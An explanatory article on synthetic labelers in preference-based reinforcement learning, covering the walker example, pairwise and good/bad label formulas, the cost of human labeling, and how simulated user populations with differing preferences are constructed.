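# Synthetic labelers in preference-based reinforcement learning: simulating people who want different things

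## What is a synthetic labeler?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent from judgments about its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that gives a number after every action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches short stretches of behaviour and says which are better, or which are good. A learning program then looks for a reward function that would explain those judgments, and the agent trains on the function it finds.

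A synthetic labeler is a program that replaces the human labeler. It scores each stretch of behaviour with its own reward function and reports only the resulting preference, not the scores. Papers also call it a synthetic oracle, scripted teacher, scripted labeler or simulated user.

### A walking robot

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard simulated robot, illustrates the vocabulary. It has a torso and two legs and moves in a vertical plane. The agent is the program that controls it. At each step the agent receives a state, here 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. It then outputs an action, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each joint. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and in practice it is a neural network.

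A step lasts 0.008 seconds and a full run has 1,000 steps, so a run lasts eight seconds unless the robot falls over first. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run. A labeler judges segments, which are short sequences of consecutive steps cut from a trajectory. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses segments of 50 steps, or 0.4 seconds of movement at the walker's default timing.

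The walker's designers wrote its reward function by hand. Every step earns one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second with a torque of 0.5 at every joint earns 1 + 2 − 0.0015 = 2.9985 points per step, or about 149.9 over a 50-step segment. The formula has no term for the regularity of the gait, and its energy penalty is too small to matter much. Someone who cares about regular gait or energy use would have to write a different formula, or judge the robot's movements and let a learner infer the formula from those judgments.

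### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that later work follows or modifies. For the walker it runs like this:

1. The policy controls the robot for a while, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts segments from the stored trajectories and chooses some to send out for judgment. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models side by side and chose the pairs of segments on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than a random choice.
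3. A labeler judges the segments.
4. The learner adjusts its reward model so that the model's predictions fit all the labels received so far.
5. The policy trains on the rewards that this model predicts, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The robot's behaviour changes, which supplies new segments, and the loop starts again.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a similar simulated walker for 500,000 steps on 1,000 labeled pairs of segments. The labels came in ten rounds of 100 pairs, 20,000 steps apart. The first 10,000 steps used no labels. During those steps, the robot moved at random and then practised producing varied behaviour, so that the first round would contain segments worth comparing.

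Kim and colleagues, for example, work offline. They collect labels once on segments from a fixed pool of trajectories, fit the reward models to those labels, and train the policies on the same pool. They avoid the online loop because it needs users to stay available throughout training and may put them or the hardware at risk from an untrained robot's actions.

Collecting labels only once is known to be risky. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. Those early labels judged the behaviour of an unskilled agent, though. The pool that Kim and colleagues used mixes random, middling and expert behaviour, so the same failure may not recur there.

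### Two kinds of label

A pairwise label says which of two segments is better. To learn from it, the learner needs a formula for how probable each answer is under a given reward model, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward model and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of its rewards over the steps of a segment $\sigma$. Then

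$$P(\sigma^1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, applied to the difference in summed reward. Suppose the learned model equals the walker's own reward function, and two 50-step segments differ only in speed. If the speeds are 2.00 and 1.98 metres per second, the sums differ by 1 and the model gives the faster segment a 73% chance of being preferred. If they are 2.0 and 1.9, the sums differ by 5 and the chance is above 99%.

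Fitting the model means adjusting $\hat r$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between predictions and labels. Christiano and colleagues counted a verdict of "equally good" as half for each side and discarded pairs that the labeler could not compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

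*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) averages the rewards over a segment, where others add them up. With the walker's own rewards, averaging would turn the gap between 2.0 and 1.9 metres per second into a probability of about 52%. The learned model then needs larger differences in reward to give the same probability as a sum would.

A good/bad label judges one segment by itself. Kim and colleagues model it with the same curve, applied now to the segment's score and not to a difference:

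$$P(\sigma \text{ is good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\hat R(\sigma)}}$$

Here $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the average learned reward over the segment. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of "good", a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −2 means 12%.

The formulas look alike but carry different information. Adding one point to every reward doesn't change the pairwise probabilities for segments of equal length, because the extra points cancel in the subtraction. Pairwise labels therefore don't determine the zero of the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. Under the good/bad formula, the same extra point makes every segment more likely to be labeled good, so zero marks the learner's estimate of where the labeler's "bad" ends and "good" begins.

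In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for labeling single segments because a person who can only compare two segments can't report that both are bad. Their method allows two or more rating classes. Its formula for the class probabilities looks different from the earlier one, but with two classes it reduces algebraically to the same logistic curve with the border written explicitly, as a function of $k(\tilde R - b)$. Here $\tilde R$ is the predicted total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $b$ is the border between "bad" and "good", and $k$ controls how sharply the probability changes at the border. The learner sets $b$ so that the number of segments it classifies as good matches the labeler's.

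Researchers use "preference" for both formats, so a paper's title doesn't reliably show what its labelers were asked. Not everyone agrees with this usage. Kim and colleagues call their good/bad verdicts "preference labels" and their method preference-based. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserve "preference-based" for relative judgments such as comparisons and rankings. They place good/bad verdicts, which they call binary critique, under the wider heading of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but acknowledge that usage is not settled. White and colleagues go further and present ratings as an alternative to preferences.

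### The hidden reward model and the learned one

Replacing the human labeler with a program changes the third step of the loop. The other steps can stay the same because the learner receives the same kind of label either way. But there are now two reward functions, which are easy to confuse.

The labeler compares segments using a hidden reward model, which a researcher writes down before training starts and the learner cannot access. The learner trains its policy on a separate, learned reward model, typically a neural network that starts with no information about the task. Only labels pass from the labeler to the learner. For example, suppose the hidden model is the task's own reward and the labeler compares the two walker segments at 2.00 and 1.98 metres per second. It computes totals of 149.9 and 148.9 points and labels the faster segment as better. The learner receives that label without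 the totals or any indication that they were close.

Kim and Choi distinguish each user $u$'s latent utility $g_u$, which represents how satisfied that user really is with a piece of behaviour, from a learned reward model $f_u$, which they call a proxy for $g_u$. They train the policies on $f_u$ and use $g_u$ for the final evaluation.

The learned model may not resemble the hidden one, because many different reward functions would produce the same small set of labels. The two models may also differ in form. In the work of Kim and colleagues, the hidden model scores a whole segment, using measures such as the regularity of the gait, while the learned model assigns a reward to each state-action pair and averages these rewards. Regularity depends on how steps follow one another, so a model that scores each pair separately can probably only approximate it.

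A hidden reward model can also produce more than one format of label. *POLAR* (2022), a software toolkit for preference learning in robotics, takes a "true utility function" from the user and uses it to generate pairwise preferences, ordinal labels (ratings on an ordered scale) and suggested improvements. White and colleagues used the same underlying reward to produce comparisons for one learner and ratings for another. However, research on synthetic feedback has dealt mainly with preferences, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025).

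Some artificial annotators are not synthetic labelers in this sense. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a method in which vision-language models, neural networks trained on images and text, compare segments in place of people. These models contain no explicit reward function that could be used to check their answers.

### From one oracle to many users

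Synthetic feedback predates deep reinforcement learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues mention a 2012 experiment in which Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli drew "synthetic" human feedback from their own statistical model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic oracle that was about as simple as a labeler can be. At each query, it immediately chose the segment with the higher total of the task's own reward. If the totals were equal, as often happened in Atari games where points are rare, it reported indifference. The researchers compared it with human contractors on simulated robots and Atari games.

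Synthetic labelers began as a comparison but became the normal way of working. In 2024, Metcalf and colleagues wrote that most development in the field relied on them, and that the error-free oracle was the most common kind.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, had objected to that oracle because people do not give perfect answers. Their benchmark supplies simulated teachers that choose partly at random, give extra weight to the end of a clip, skip queries, declare ties or make mistakes. On any given task, all of these teachers judge by the same ground-truth reward, so their disagreements come from how they answer, not from what they want.

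Researchers next varied what the labelers want. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argued that existing methods cannot account for differences between people. They used simulated control tasks to test a learner that infers a separate reward function for each user. In 2026 several groups built populations of labelers. In *LEMUR* (2026), several teachers weigh the same reward components differently, and the agent observes neither the components nor the utility that each teacher derives from them. Kim and colleagues simulate 30 users who weigh aspects of a robot's movement differently. Kim and Choi simulate up to 100 users, who differ in the speed they like and, in some versions, in how much they care about energy use or the height of the robot's body.

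In such a population, two labelers can disagree without either being wrong. If one labeler's hidden model rewards speed and another's rewards low effort, the first can correctly label a sprinting walker "good" and the second can correctly label it "bad". A learner that treats this disagreement as noise and averages it away loses the differences in preference that the experimenter built in.

Researchers still use single oracles. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026) uses one synthetic labeler in its main experiments, which always prefers the option with the higher summed reward. On labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods compared predicted the labels well, and none did better by choosing its queries than by picking them at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd's labels mixed several distinct preferences. This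 is plausible, but the main experiments could not have tested it because their labeler had only one reward function.

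## Why use synthetic labelers instead of people?

Researchers usually use synthetic labelers because collecting human labels takes effort, and Metcalf and colleagues give the same reason. For many studies, though, other advantages matter more than saving money. Programs can answer again whenever an experiment is repeated, and they let researchers check a result against a known answer and set how much the labelers disagree and how often they err.

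### Cost and speed

The study by Metcalf and colleagues shows how large the human effort can become. They trained a simulated walker on three tasks: standing, walking and running. For each task they sent out 200 pairs of segments in each of ten rounds, and 50 people judged every pair. That makes 200 × 10 × 50 = 100,000 judgments per task. In all, 2,033 people gave an average of 138 judgments each, or about 280,000. (This fits the design if the first round, in which all three tasks used the same pairs, counts only once.)

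Metcalf and colleagues paid people per pair but don't report the rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes preference experiments that paid participants about $15 an hour. The table applies that hourly rate to labeling jobs of different sizes, assuming each judgment takes ten seconds, which is enough time to watch a four-second clip twice and answer.

| Labeling job | Judgments | Hours | Pay |
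|---|---|---|---|
| One walker policy, one person per pair | 1,000 | 2.8 | $42 |
| 30 labelers with 50 labels each | 1,500 | 4.2 | $63 |
| One policy for an Atari game | 5,500 | 15.3 | $229 |
| The crowd of Metcalf and colleagues, per task | 100,000 | 278 | $4,167 |

The Atari figure comes from *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which reports that early work on those games used over 5,500 labels per policy. The estimates leave out platform fees, instructions and quality checks. Ten seconds per label may also be too short. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took 56 to 57 seconds on average to judge conversations, though that is a slower task than watching robot clips. At that pace, the last row of the table would come to nearly 1,600 hours and $24,000.

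However, Metcalf and colleagues collected most of the 100,000 judgments to study how much people agree, which is why they asked 50 people about each pair. The learner received only the majority answer, and it trained on 100 of the 200 pairs in each round. Someone who only wants to train one walker can collect the labels in an afternoon.

Several studies have used human labelers. *PAWS* (2026) used ten people who were not among its authors. Each compared 50 pairs of clips on each of two robot-arm tasks, which gave 500 comparisons per task. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used five volunteers, and *CLARIFY* (2025) used its own researchers. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) hired about 100 people with no background in robotics and collected labels on 2,000 pairs per task for nearly all of its 30 tasks.

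Synthetic labelers also save time. In an online experiment, the program usually stops after each batch of queries and waits for answers. A synthetic labeler replies at once, while a crowd may need hours or days. Yuan and colleagues reduced the waiting by letting the robot train while people labeled. Their program queued 20 new pairs every 10,000 steps and refitted the reward model after every 50 answers. With 200 human labels, a simulated walker learned to do repeated front flips.

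An experiment that uses only synthetic labelers also cannot measure how long people take to answer, which matters when comparing methods because some kinds of question take people longer than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore compares methods by minutes of human feedback rather than number of queries. Its preference queries took longer than the simpler labels used by a rival method, so comparing equal numbers of queries would have favored the preference methods. They still performed considerably better after 20 minutes of feedback. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that the time per label falls when annotators judge the same pair of videos on several criteria.

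### Repetition

Researchers usually train several policies. They compare a new method with existing ones, remove its components one at a time to see which matter (an ablation), and repeat every run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Testing five methods on three tasks with ten seeds takes 150 runs. At 1,000 labels per run, that is 150,000 labels, even if only one person labels each pair.

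Old labels are of limited help in an online experiment, because each policy behaves differently and the program draws its questions from that behaviour. After the first round, the walkers that Metcalf and colleagues trained on human labels moved differently from those trained on synthetic labels, so the next round needed judgments on different pairs. A synthetic labeler can score segments that nobody foresaw, while human labelers have to come back to judge them.

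Metcalf and colleagues ran ten seeds from one round of human labeling, each using 100 pairs drawn at random from the 200 that the crowd had judged. This shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of pairs, but all ten sets share the same crowd's answers. Ten independent rounds of labeling throughout training would have taken a million judgments per task, so the need for repeated runs is a strong reason to use synthetic labelers in online research.

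This reason is weaker in offline learning. Kim and colleagues draw all their segments from a fixed pool, so every method could train on the same human labels. Yuan and colleagues published their human labels for this kind of reuse and trained three offline algorithms on them.

The same difficulty arises when someone has to judge the finished policies. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues test eight learners, including three versions of their own method, on four robots. They draw the population of 30 labelers three times and estimate each labeler's satisfaction from 20 runs of the policy that serves that labeler. If a person judged just one clip from each run, this would take 8 × 4 × 3 × 30 × 20 = 57,600 judgments, compared with 27,000 training labels for the same experiments.

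### A known answer

A researcher who wrote the labeler's reward function can compute how that labeler would score any behaviour, including the behaviour of the final policy. In the work of Kim and colleagues, each labeler's score is a weighted average of three measures of movement, each between 0 and 1. Take a labeler that gives a weight of 0.7 to energy efficiency, 0.2 to stability and 0.1 to a regular gait. If the final policy averages 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 on these measures, the labeler's satisfaction is

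$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.64$$

The learned reward model can't replace this calculation. The test is meant to detect policies that earn a high learned reward because the learned model is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also use the hidden weights to check how well their method groups labelers with similar preferences. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For a given labeler, let $a$ be the average distance between its weights and those of the others in its group, and let $b$ be the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

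$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is 0.8. A negative score means that the labeler is closer to another group than to its own. Researchers can't measure these distances for real people, who have no recorded weights. They could still hold back some of each person's labels and test whether the group's reward model predicts them, but a wrong prediction might result from an incorrect label.

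People can also judge a finished policy directly. Yuan and colleagues trained a walker to move with different degrees of human-likeness and showed five evaluators videos of it at three settings. All five identified the most human-like video, and four identified the least human-like. This is a sensible way to test a quality that nobody has a formula for, but it gives only a rough ranking and needs new judgments for every new policy.

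In most of their other experiments, Yuan and colleagues scored policies with the benchmark's own reward, even policies trained on human labels. They list this as a limitation, because a real application may have no such reward. A synthetic labeler adds little in tasks that have an outside measure of success, such as whether a simulated car reaches its destination. No such measure exists for the satisfaction of 30 users who want different things, so the best reason to use synthetic labelers there is that their preferences are known and can be used to score the policy.

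However, the answer is exact only for the formula. In the kind of comparison shown to volunteers for *Residual Reward Models*, most people preferred the segment with the lower total reward, because movement that scores well can still look clumsy. A satisfaction of 0.64 therefore measures how well the policy fits the hidden model, and a person with similar priorities might still dislike the robot's walk.

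### Control

Researchers can change one property of a synthetic population and hold the others fixed. Kim and colleagues vary the number of labels per labeler from 10 to 500 and how preferences are distributed, with labelers in two or three groups, near the extremes, or scattered at random. They also add simulated errors that alter 16% or 28% of the labels. If a method fails only at 28%, researchers can attribute the failure to the errors, provided the labelers and clips stayed the same.

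Part of this would work with people. A team with 500 labels from each person can train on the first 10 or the first 100, and can leave some people out to test a smaller population. Error and disagreement are harder to separate. When two people judge a clip differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things, and the team can't tell which from the labels alone. Even 50 judgments per pair measure only the total disagreement from both causes.

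Instructions give researchers some influence over human answers. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a simulated left turn in traffic, using 300 segments that experts had labeled. Crowdworkers labeled segments first with only a description of the task, then with five worked examples added, and finally with a filter that discarded labels below a set accuracy. Each addition raised agreement with the experts, which ended at 98%. But the procedure treats the experts' answers as correct, so the filter would also discard the labels of anyone whose preferences differed from the experts'.

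Teaching people also takes time. In the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants who learned a specific model of preference needed about twice as long as those who did not, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75. Control is therefore a strong reason to use programs in research on error and disagreement, but it matters less in a study that only tests whether more labels help.

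### When people could have done the labeling

The grouping experiments of Kim and colleagues use 30 labelers with 50 labels each, or 1,500 labels per robot. If people did this labeling at ten seconds a label, each would need a little over eight minutes. The ten people who labeled for *PAWS* each made twice as many comparisons, 100. People can also judge segments this short. *CLARIFY* used its researchers' judgments of clips of the same length, 50 steps, which lasted 1.5 seconds on its robot-arm tasks.

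Kim and colleagues say they use synthetic labelers to follow the evaluation practice of earlier work and to test their method across a wide range of preference distributions. They don't mention cost, which would be a poor explanation anyway, since 90 people could produce the 27,000 training labels for the main comparison in about 50 minutes each, for roughly $1,100 in total pay. Human labels could have trained the reward models, but they could not have supplied the hidden weights for the silhouette scores or a population with exactly 28% of its labels altered. Judging all the finished policies would also have taken people twice as long as producing the training labels.

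Leaving people out altogether is harder to justify given the same arithmetic. A session with 30 volunteers on one robot would have cost little and could have run alongside the simulation, but Kim and colleagues leave real people's preferences to future work.

### Labels for research and labels for deployment

These reasons all concern developing methods. A synthetic labeler with a written reward function has little use in training a customer's robot, because anyone who can write down the right reward can train the robot on it directly. Reducing that reward to "good" or "bad" only discards information. In research, the hidden model stands in for wishes that nobody has managed to write down.

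Machine labels that train a deployed system have to come from somewhere else, such as a vision-language model. If these labels consistently favour the wrong behaviour, the system will learn it. But a researcher comparing methods can tolerate such errors as long as the method that does best with synthetic labels also does best with human ones.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used simulated labelers to analyse methods of training language models, not to produce a good model from simulated data. Dubois and colleagues prompted existing models to imitate human annotators at $6 per 1,000 judgments, which they put at a fiftieth of the price of human labels. They then trained models by the same methods on simulated and on human labels, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, or 0.94 without some models that they had evaluated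 but not trained. They intended researchers to choose a method in the simulator and then train the actual system on feedback from people.

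## How does each labeler get its own reward model?

When simulated labelers want different things, each one needs its own hidden reward model. Researchers usually write one formula with a few adjustable numbers and set those numbers differently for each labeler, rather than writing every model from scratch, so the labelers differ only in ways the researchers chose.

### Weights over shared descriptors

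Kim and colleagues call their three measures of movement "descriptors". They choose the descriptors to suit the robot, and all the labelers for a given robot share the same three. For the walker and the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the descriptors are energy efficiency, postural stability and gait regularity. For the four-legged Ant and the HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, they are postural stability, directional consistency and target-speed tracking.

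The labelers differ in their preference weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. For a segment $\sigma$ with descriptors $\phi(\sigma)$, labeler $i$'s weighted average is

$$s_i(\sigma) = w_i \cdot \phi(\sigma) = w_{i1}\phi_1(\sigma) + w_{i2}\phi_2(\sigma) + w_{i3}\phi_3(\sigma)$$

The possible sets of weights form a triangle, which mathematicians call a simplex. A labeler at a corner scores segments by one descriptor alone, and a labeler at the centre weights all three equally.

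The earlier labeler gives weights of 0.7 to energy efficiency, 0.2 to stability and 0.1 to gait regularity. A second labeler gives the same qualities weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The table shows how each would score two imaginary segments.

| Segment | Energy efficiency | Stability | Gait regularity | Score from the efficiency labeler | Score from the regularity labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
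| Slow shuffle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Brisk, even walk | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The first labeler prefers the shuffle and the second prefers the walk. Stability has no effect on either choice, because it is the same in both segments.

A weighted average also fixes how much of one descriptor makes up for a loss in another. For the first labeler, a gain of 0.1 in efficiency makes up for a loss of 0.7 in regularity, however irregular the gait already is. A person might accept a slightly uneven gait to save energy but reject a lurching one no matter how much energy it saved. A weighted average can't represent that preference unless the regularity descriptor itself drops sharply for lurching gaits.

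Kim and colleagues call their descriptors nonlinear and name them, but they don't give formulas, so another team couldn't rebuild these labelers from the paper alone. The formulas could matter a great deal. For example, a robot that stands still scores very well if energy efficiency means low torque per step, but badly if it means low energy per metre travelled.

### A personal target

The weights determine how much tracking the target speed counts, but not what the target speed is. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, the descriptors depend on the robot and not on the labeler, so all labelers who judge the Ant share one target speed, and none can want a slower Ant than the others do.

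Adding plain speed as a descriptor would not help. Suppose someone's favourite speed is 3 metres per second, and hold everything else about the movement constant. The score for 3 has to be higher than the scores for both 2 and 4. But a linear score $s(v) = av + c$ satisfies

$$s(3) = \frac{s(2) + s(4)}{2}$$

and an average can't be greater than both of the numbers that go into it. If $a$ is positive, faster is always better, and if $a$ is negative, slower is always better. No choice of weight can express "this speed, no faster".

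Kim and Choi instead give each user a preferred target. At each step, the simulator measures the robot's behaviour $d_t$, such as its speed. The utility of user $u$ at that step is

$$g_u(d_t) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert (d_t - c_u) \oslash \eta_u \rVert^2}{b_u}\right)$$

Here $c_u$ is the target, $\eta_u$ is the user's tolerance for each aspect of behaviour, and $b_u$ is a bandwidth that widens or narrows the whole curve. The symbol $\oslash$ means that each miss is divided by its own tolerance. Utility is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 on either side, in the shape of a bell. With a target of 3 metres per second, a tolerance of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 1, a speed of 3.25 gives 0.78, a speed of 3.5 gives 0.37, and a speed of 4 gives only 0.02. (These values are for illustration, because Kim and Choi don't report the tolerances and bandwidths they used.)

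An error-free labeler compares two segments by adding up the utilities of each segment's 25 steps and choosing the one with the larger total. This total roughly measures how long the robot stays close to the target speed. For example, a robot that moves steadily at 3.5 metres per second averages a utility of 0.37 per step, while one that spends half its steps at 3 and half at 4.5 averages 0.50. The labeler prefers the second robot, even though its speed is further from the target on average, because utility barely drops any further once a step is far from the target.

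In two of the four test settings, users have two targets, which are speed and energy use for the HalfCheetah and speed and height for the Hopper. The squared misses add inside the exponential, so the utility is the product of two bell curves, one for each target. With a bandwidth of 1, a robot that moves at exactly the right speed but misses the energy target by two tolerances gets a utility of 0.02. Under a weighted average, a perfect result on one target would have made up for much of the miss on the other. Tolerances partly replace the weights in the other formula, since a user with a small tolerance for energy loses utility quickly as energy use moves away from the target.

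A linear formula can imitate a target if it has more descriptors to work with. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-(v-c)^2 = 2cv - v^2 - c^2$$

The last term is the same for every segment, so it doesn't affect comparisons. A weight of $2c$ on speed and −1 on squared speed would therefore rank steady movements exactly as a user with target $c$ would. But the −1 is not allowed when weights must be non-negative, as they must for Kim and colleagues.

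### Contrasting pairs set by hand

When an experiment needs only two labelers, researchers can choose the reward values by hand to make the labelers contrast. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulated car on a busy highway, giving each labeler a different set of rewards for events on the road.

| Event | Labeler-CL | Labeler-RL |
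|---|---|---|
| Changing lane | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Driving further to the right | 0 | up to 0.5 |
| High speed | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Low speed | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Crash | −1.7 | −1.9 |

They then rescaled each set of rewards to run from −1 to 1. Jiang and colleagues trained a driving agent on each set and used the agent, rather than the rewards themselves, to label segments. For each ten-step segment, the agent uses its estimate of future reward to find the step where the learner's action falls furthest short of the one it would have taken. It then returns its own action for that step, which the researchers call a corrective action.

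Labeler-CL drives faster, changes lanes more often and crashes more than Labeler-RL, which keeps to the right. These differences would be hard to predict from the table. Both labelers earn the same bonus for changing lanes, yet lane changes make up 18% of Labeler-CL's actions and only 4% of Labeler-RL's, probably because Labeler-RL loses reward when it leaves the right-hand lanes. Labeler-RL also drives slower despite having the larger raw reward for high speed. Some of the contrast may come from skill rather than the rewards, because Labeler-CL trained for 330,000 steps and Labeler-RL for 990,000, and neither is necessarily as good as it could be.

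Jiang and colleagues used the two labelers to test a method that learns from corrective actions together with an imperfect reward function. With Labeler-CL, the method nearly matched the labeler's own driving and beat most of the methods it was compared with, though one of them did about as well on crashes and distance covered. They repeated the experiment with Labeler-RL and reached the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the method only suits one style of driving. But each car learned from only one labeler, so the experiments don't test what happens when both teach the same car.

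Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, put two disagreeing labelers into one experiment. Alice is an expert and Bob is not, and both compare pairs of responses written by language models. Each scores a response by

$$r = w \cdot (\text{correctness}, \text{coherence}, \text{complexity}, \text{verbosity})$$

Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. If one response scores one point higher than another on correctness and three points higher on verbosity, and they are otherwise equal, Alice prefers it by 1.04 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.05. The four scores are real people's ratings from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, so only the weights are synthetic. Alice's weights come from the HelpSteer2 team, which had used them for a standard test of reward models. Min and colleagues tried five sets of weights for Bob.

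Alice's weights don't sum to 1, and they don't need to, because doubling them all would double every score without changing any comparison. The scale of the weights does matter for a labeler that calls a segment good when its score passes a fixed threshold, because doubling the weights would make more segments pass.

Bob labeled 8,218 pairs and Alice only 432. Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used influence functions to estimate how much each label raised or lowered the model's error on Alice's pairs. A standard classifier then worked out new weights for Bob from the ratings of the most helpful and most harmful examples. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rose by 0.45. Two simpler ways of picking out these examples made Bob worse.

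The experiment assumes that Alice and Bob see the same correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in every response. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real experts and novices might rate these qualities differently. If a novice mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, changing the weights may not fix the problem.

### Neural networks as simulated users

Correctness and verbosity leave out much of what people like or dislike in a piece of writing, and it's hard to write formulas for the rest. *PersonalLLM* (2024) avoids the problem by building simulated users from ten existing reward models, neural networks that rate responses to a prompt. *PAFO* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same kind. Each prompt comes with eight responses from language models such as GPT-4o, and each of the ten reward models scores every response. A user is a set of ten non-negative coefficients $u_1, \dots,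 u_{10}$ that sum to 1, and the user's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$s_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} u_k R_k(x, y)$$

where $R_k$ is the score from the $k$-th reward model. The form is the same as for the walker's labelers, except that neural networks have replaced the descriptors.

The coefficients come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across reward models. A small $\alpha$ usually puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model, while a large $\alpha$ gives every user close to the same even mixture, so their preferences are similar.

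*PersonalLLM* compares populations of 1,000 users with $\alpha$ set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The sum of a user's squared coefficients shows what these settings mean. It equals 1 if a single reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten share it equally, and its average under this distribution is

$$\frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + 10\alpha}$$

This gives 0.92, 0.70 and 0.55 for the three settings. At 0.01, the typical user is therefore almost a copy of one reward model, and *PersonalLLM* finds that users cluster tightly around the ten models at that setting. A population of 1,000 then behaves more like ten types of user, with about 100 users of each type.

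To measure disagreement, *PersonalLLM* has every simulated user choose a favourite among the eight responses and records the most popular response's share of the votes. It also counts how often each of the eight language models wins. The simulated users spread their choices fairly widely over the eight models, whereas persona prompting, which asks a language model to answer as different people would, strongly favoured four of them. This is some indirect evidence that mixing reward models gives more varied users. It is indirect because users could all agree on every prompt and still spread their votes over all eight models, if different models won on different prompts. The vote share for each prompt is therefore a better measure of disagreement.

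The ten reward models also limit how much users can disagree. If two users are each almost a copy of a different model, they disagree about as often as those two models do. According to *PAFO*, all ten models do well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, so they must agree on many of the test's cases.

Users built this way are also harder to interpret. Nobody wrote down what each neural network rewards, so a weight of 0.7 on a network doesn't have the plain meaning that a weight of 0.7 on energy efficiency does. Researchers can still compute a user's score for any new response, but they have to study the user's choices to learn what the user likes. *PersonalLLM* includes such an analysis.

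In the formulas above, "weights" means the few coefficients that set how much each descriptor, rating or reward model counts. In writing about neural networks, the word usually means the parameters inside the network, which training adjusts. Alice and Bob have four coefficients each, while the reward model that Min and colleagues train on Bob's labels has about 42 million parameters. Updating Bob's weights changes his four coefficients, whereas retraining the reward model changes its parameters. A simulated user of the *PersonalLLM* type has ten coefficients, which differ from user to user, and ten networks, whose parameters are fixed and the same for everyone.

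Some learners also use coefficients. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) assumes that every person's reward is a combination of a few shared reward functions, so the learner only has to estimate a few coefficients for a new user instead of training another network. This assumption is exactly true of users built as weighted sums, so testing on them could make such a method look better than it would with people. The paper reports tests on users imitated by language models and on real people, where this advantage isn't built in.

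### Drawing a population

After fixing the formula, the researcher chooses the values for each labeler. Kim and colleagues use several distributions. In one, the labelers form separate groups, which gives the researchers' clustering method a correct answer to find. In another, the labelers lie near the edges of the triangle and give at least one descriptor almost no weight. In a third, the labelers are scattered at random and may form no natural groups, so the method has to divide a continuous range of preferences.

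Random weights can follow different distributions. If a program draws three numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them by their sum, the weights cluster near the middle of the triangle. A Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 1$ covers the triangle evenly, and the largest of the three weights then averages 0.61, so most labelers have a fairly clear favourite. Kim and colleagues plot the weights they drew but don't name the distribution.

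Language-model benchmarks can also divide labelers into groups. Besides its mixtures of reward models, *PAFO* uses a second dataset with 500 simulated users, each of one of five types defined by preferred response style.

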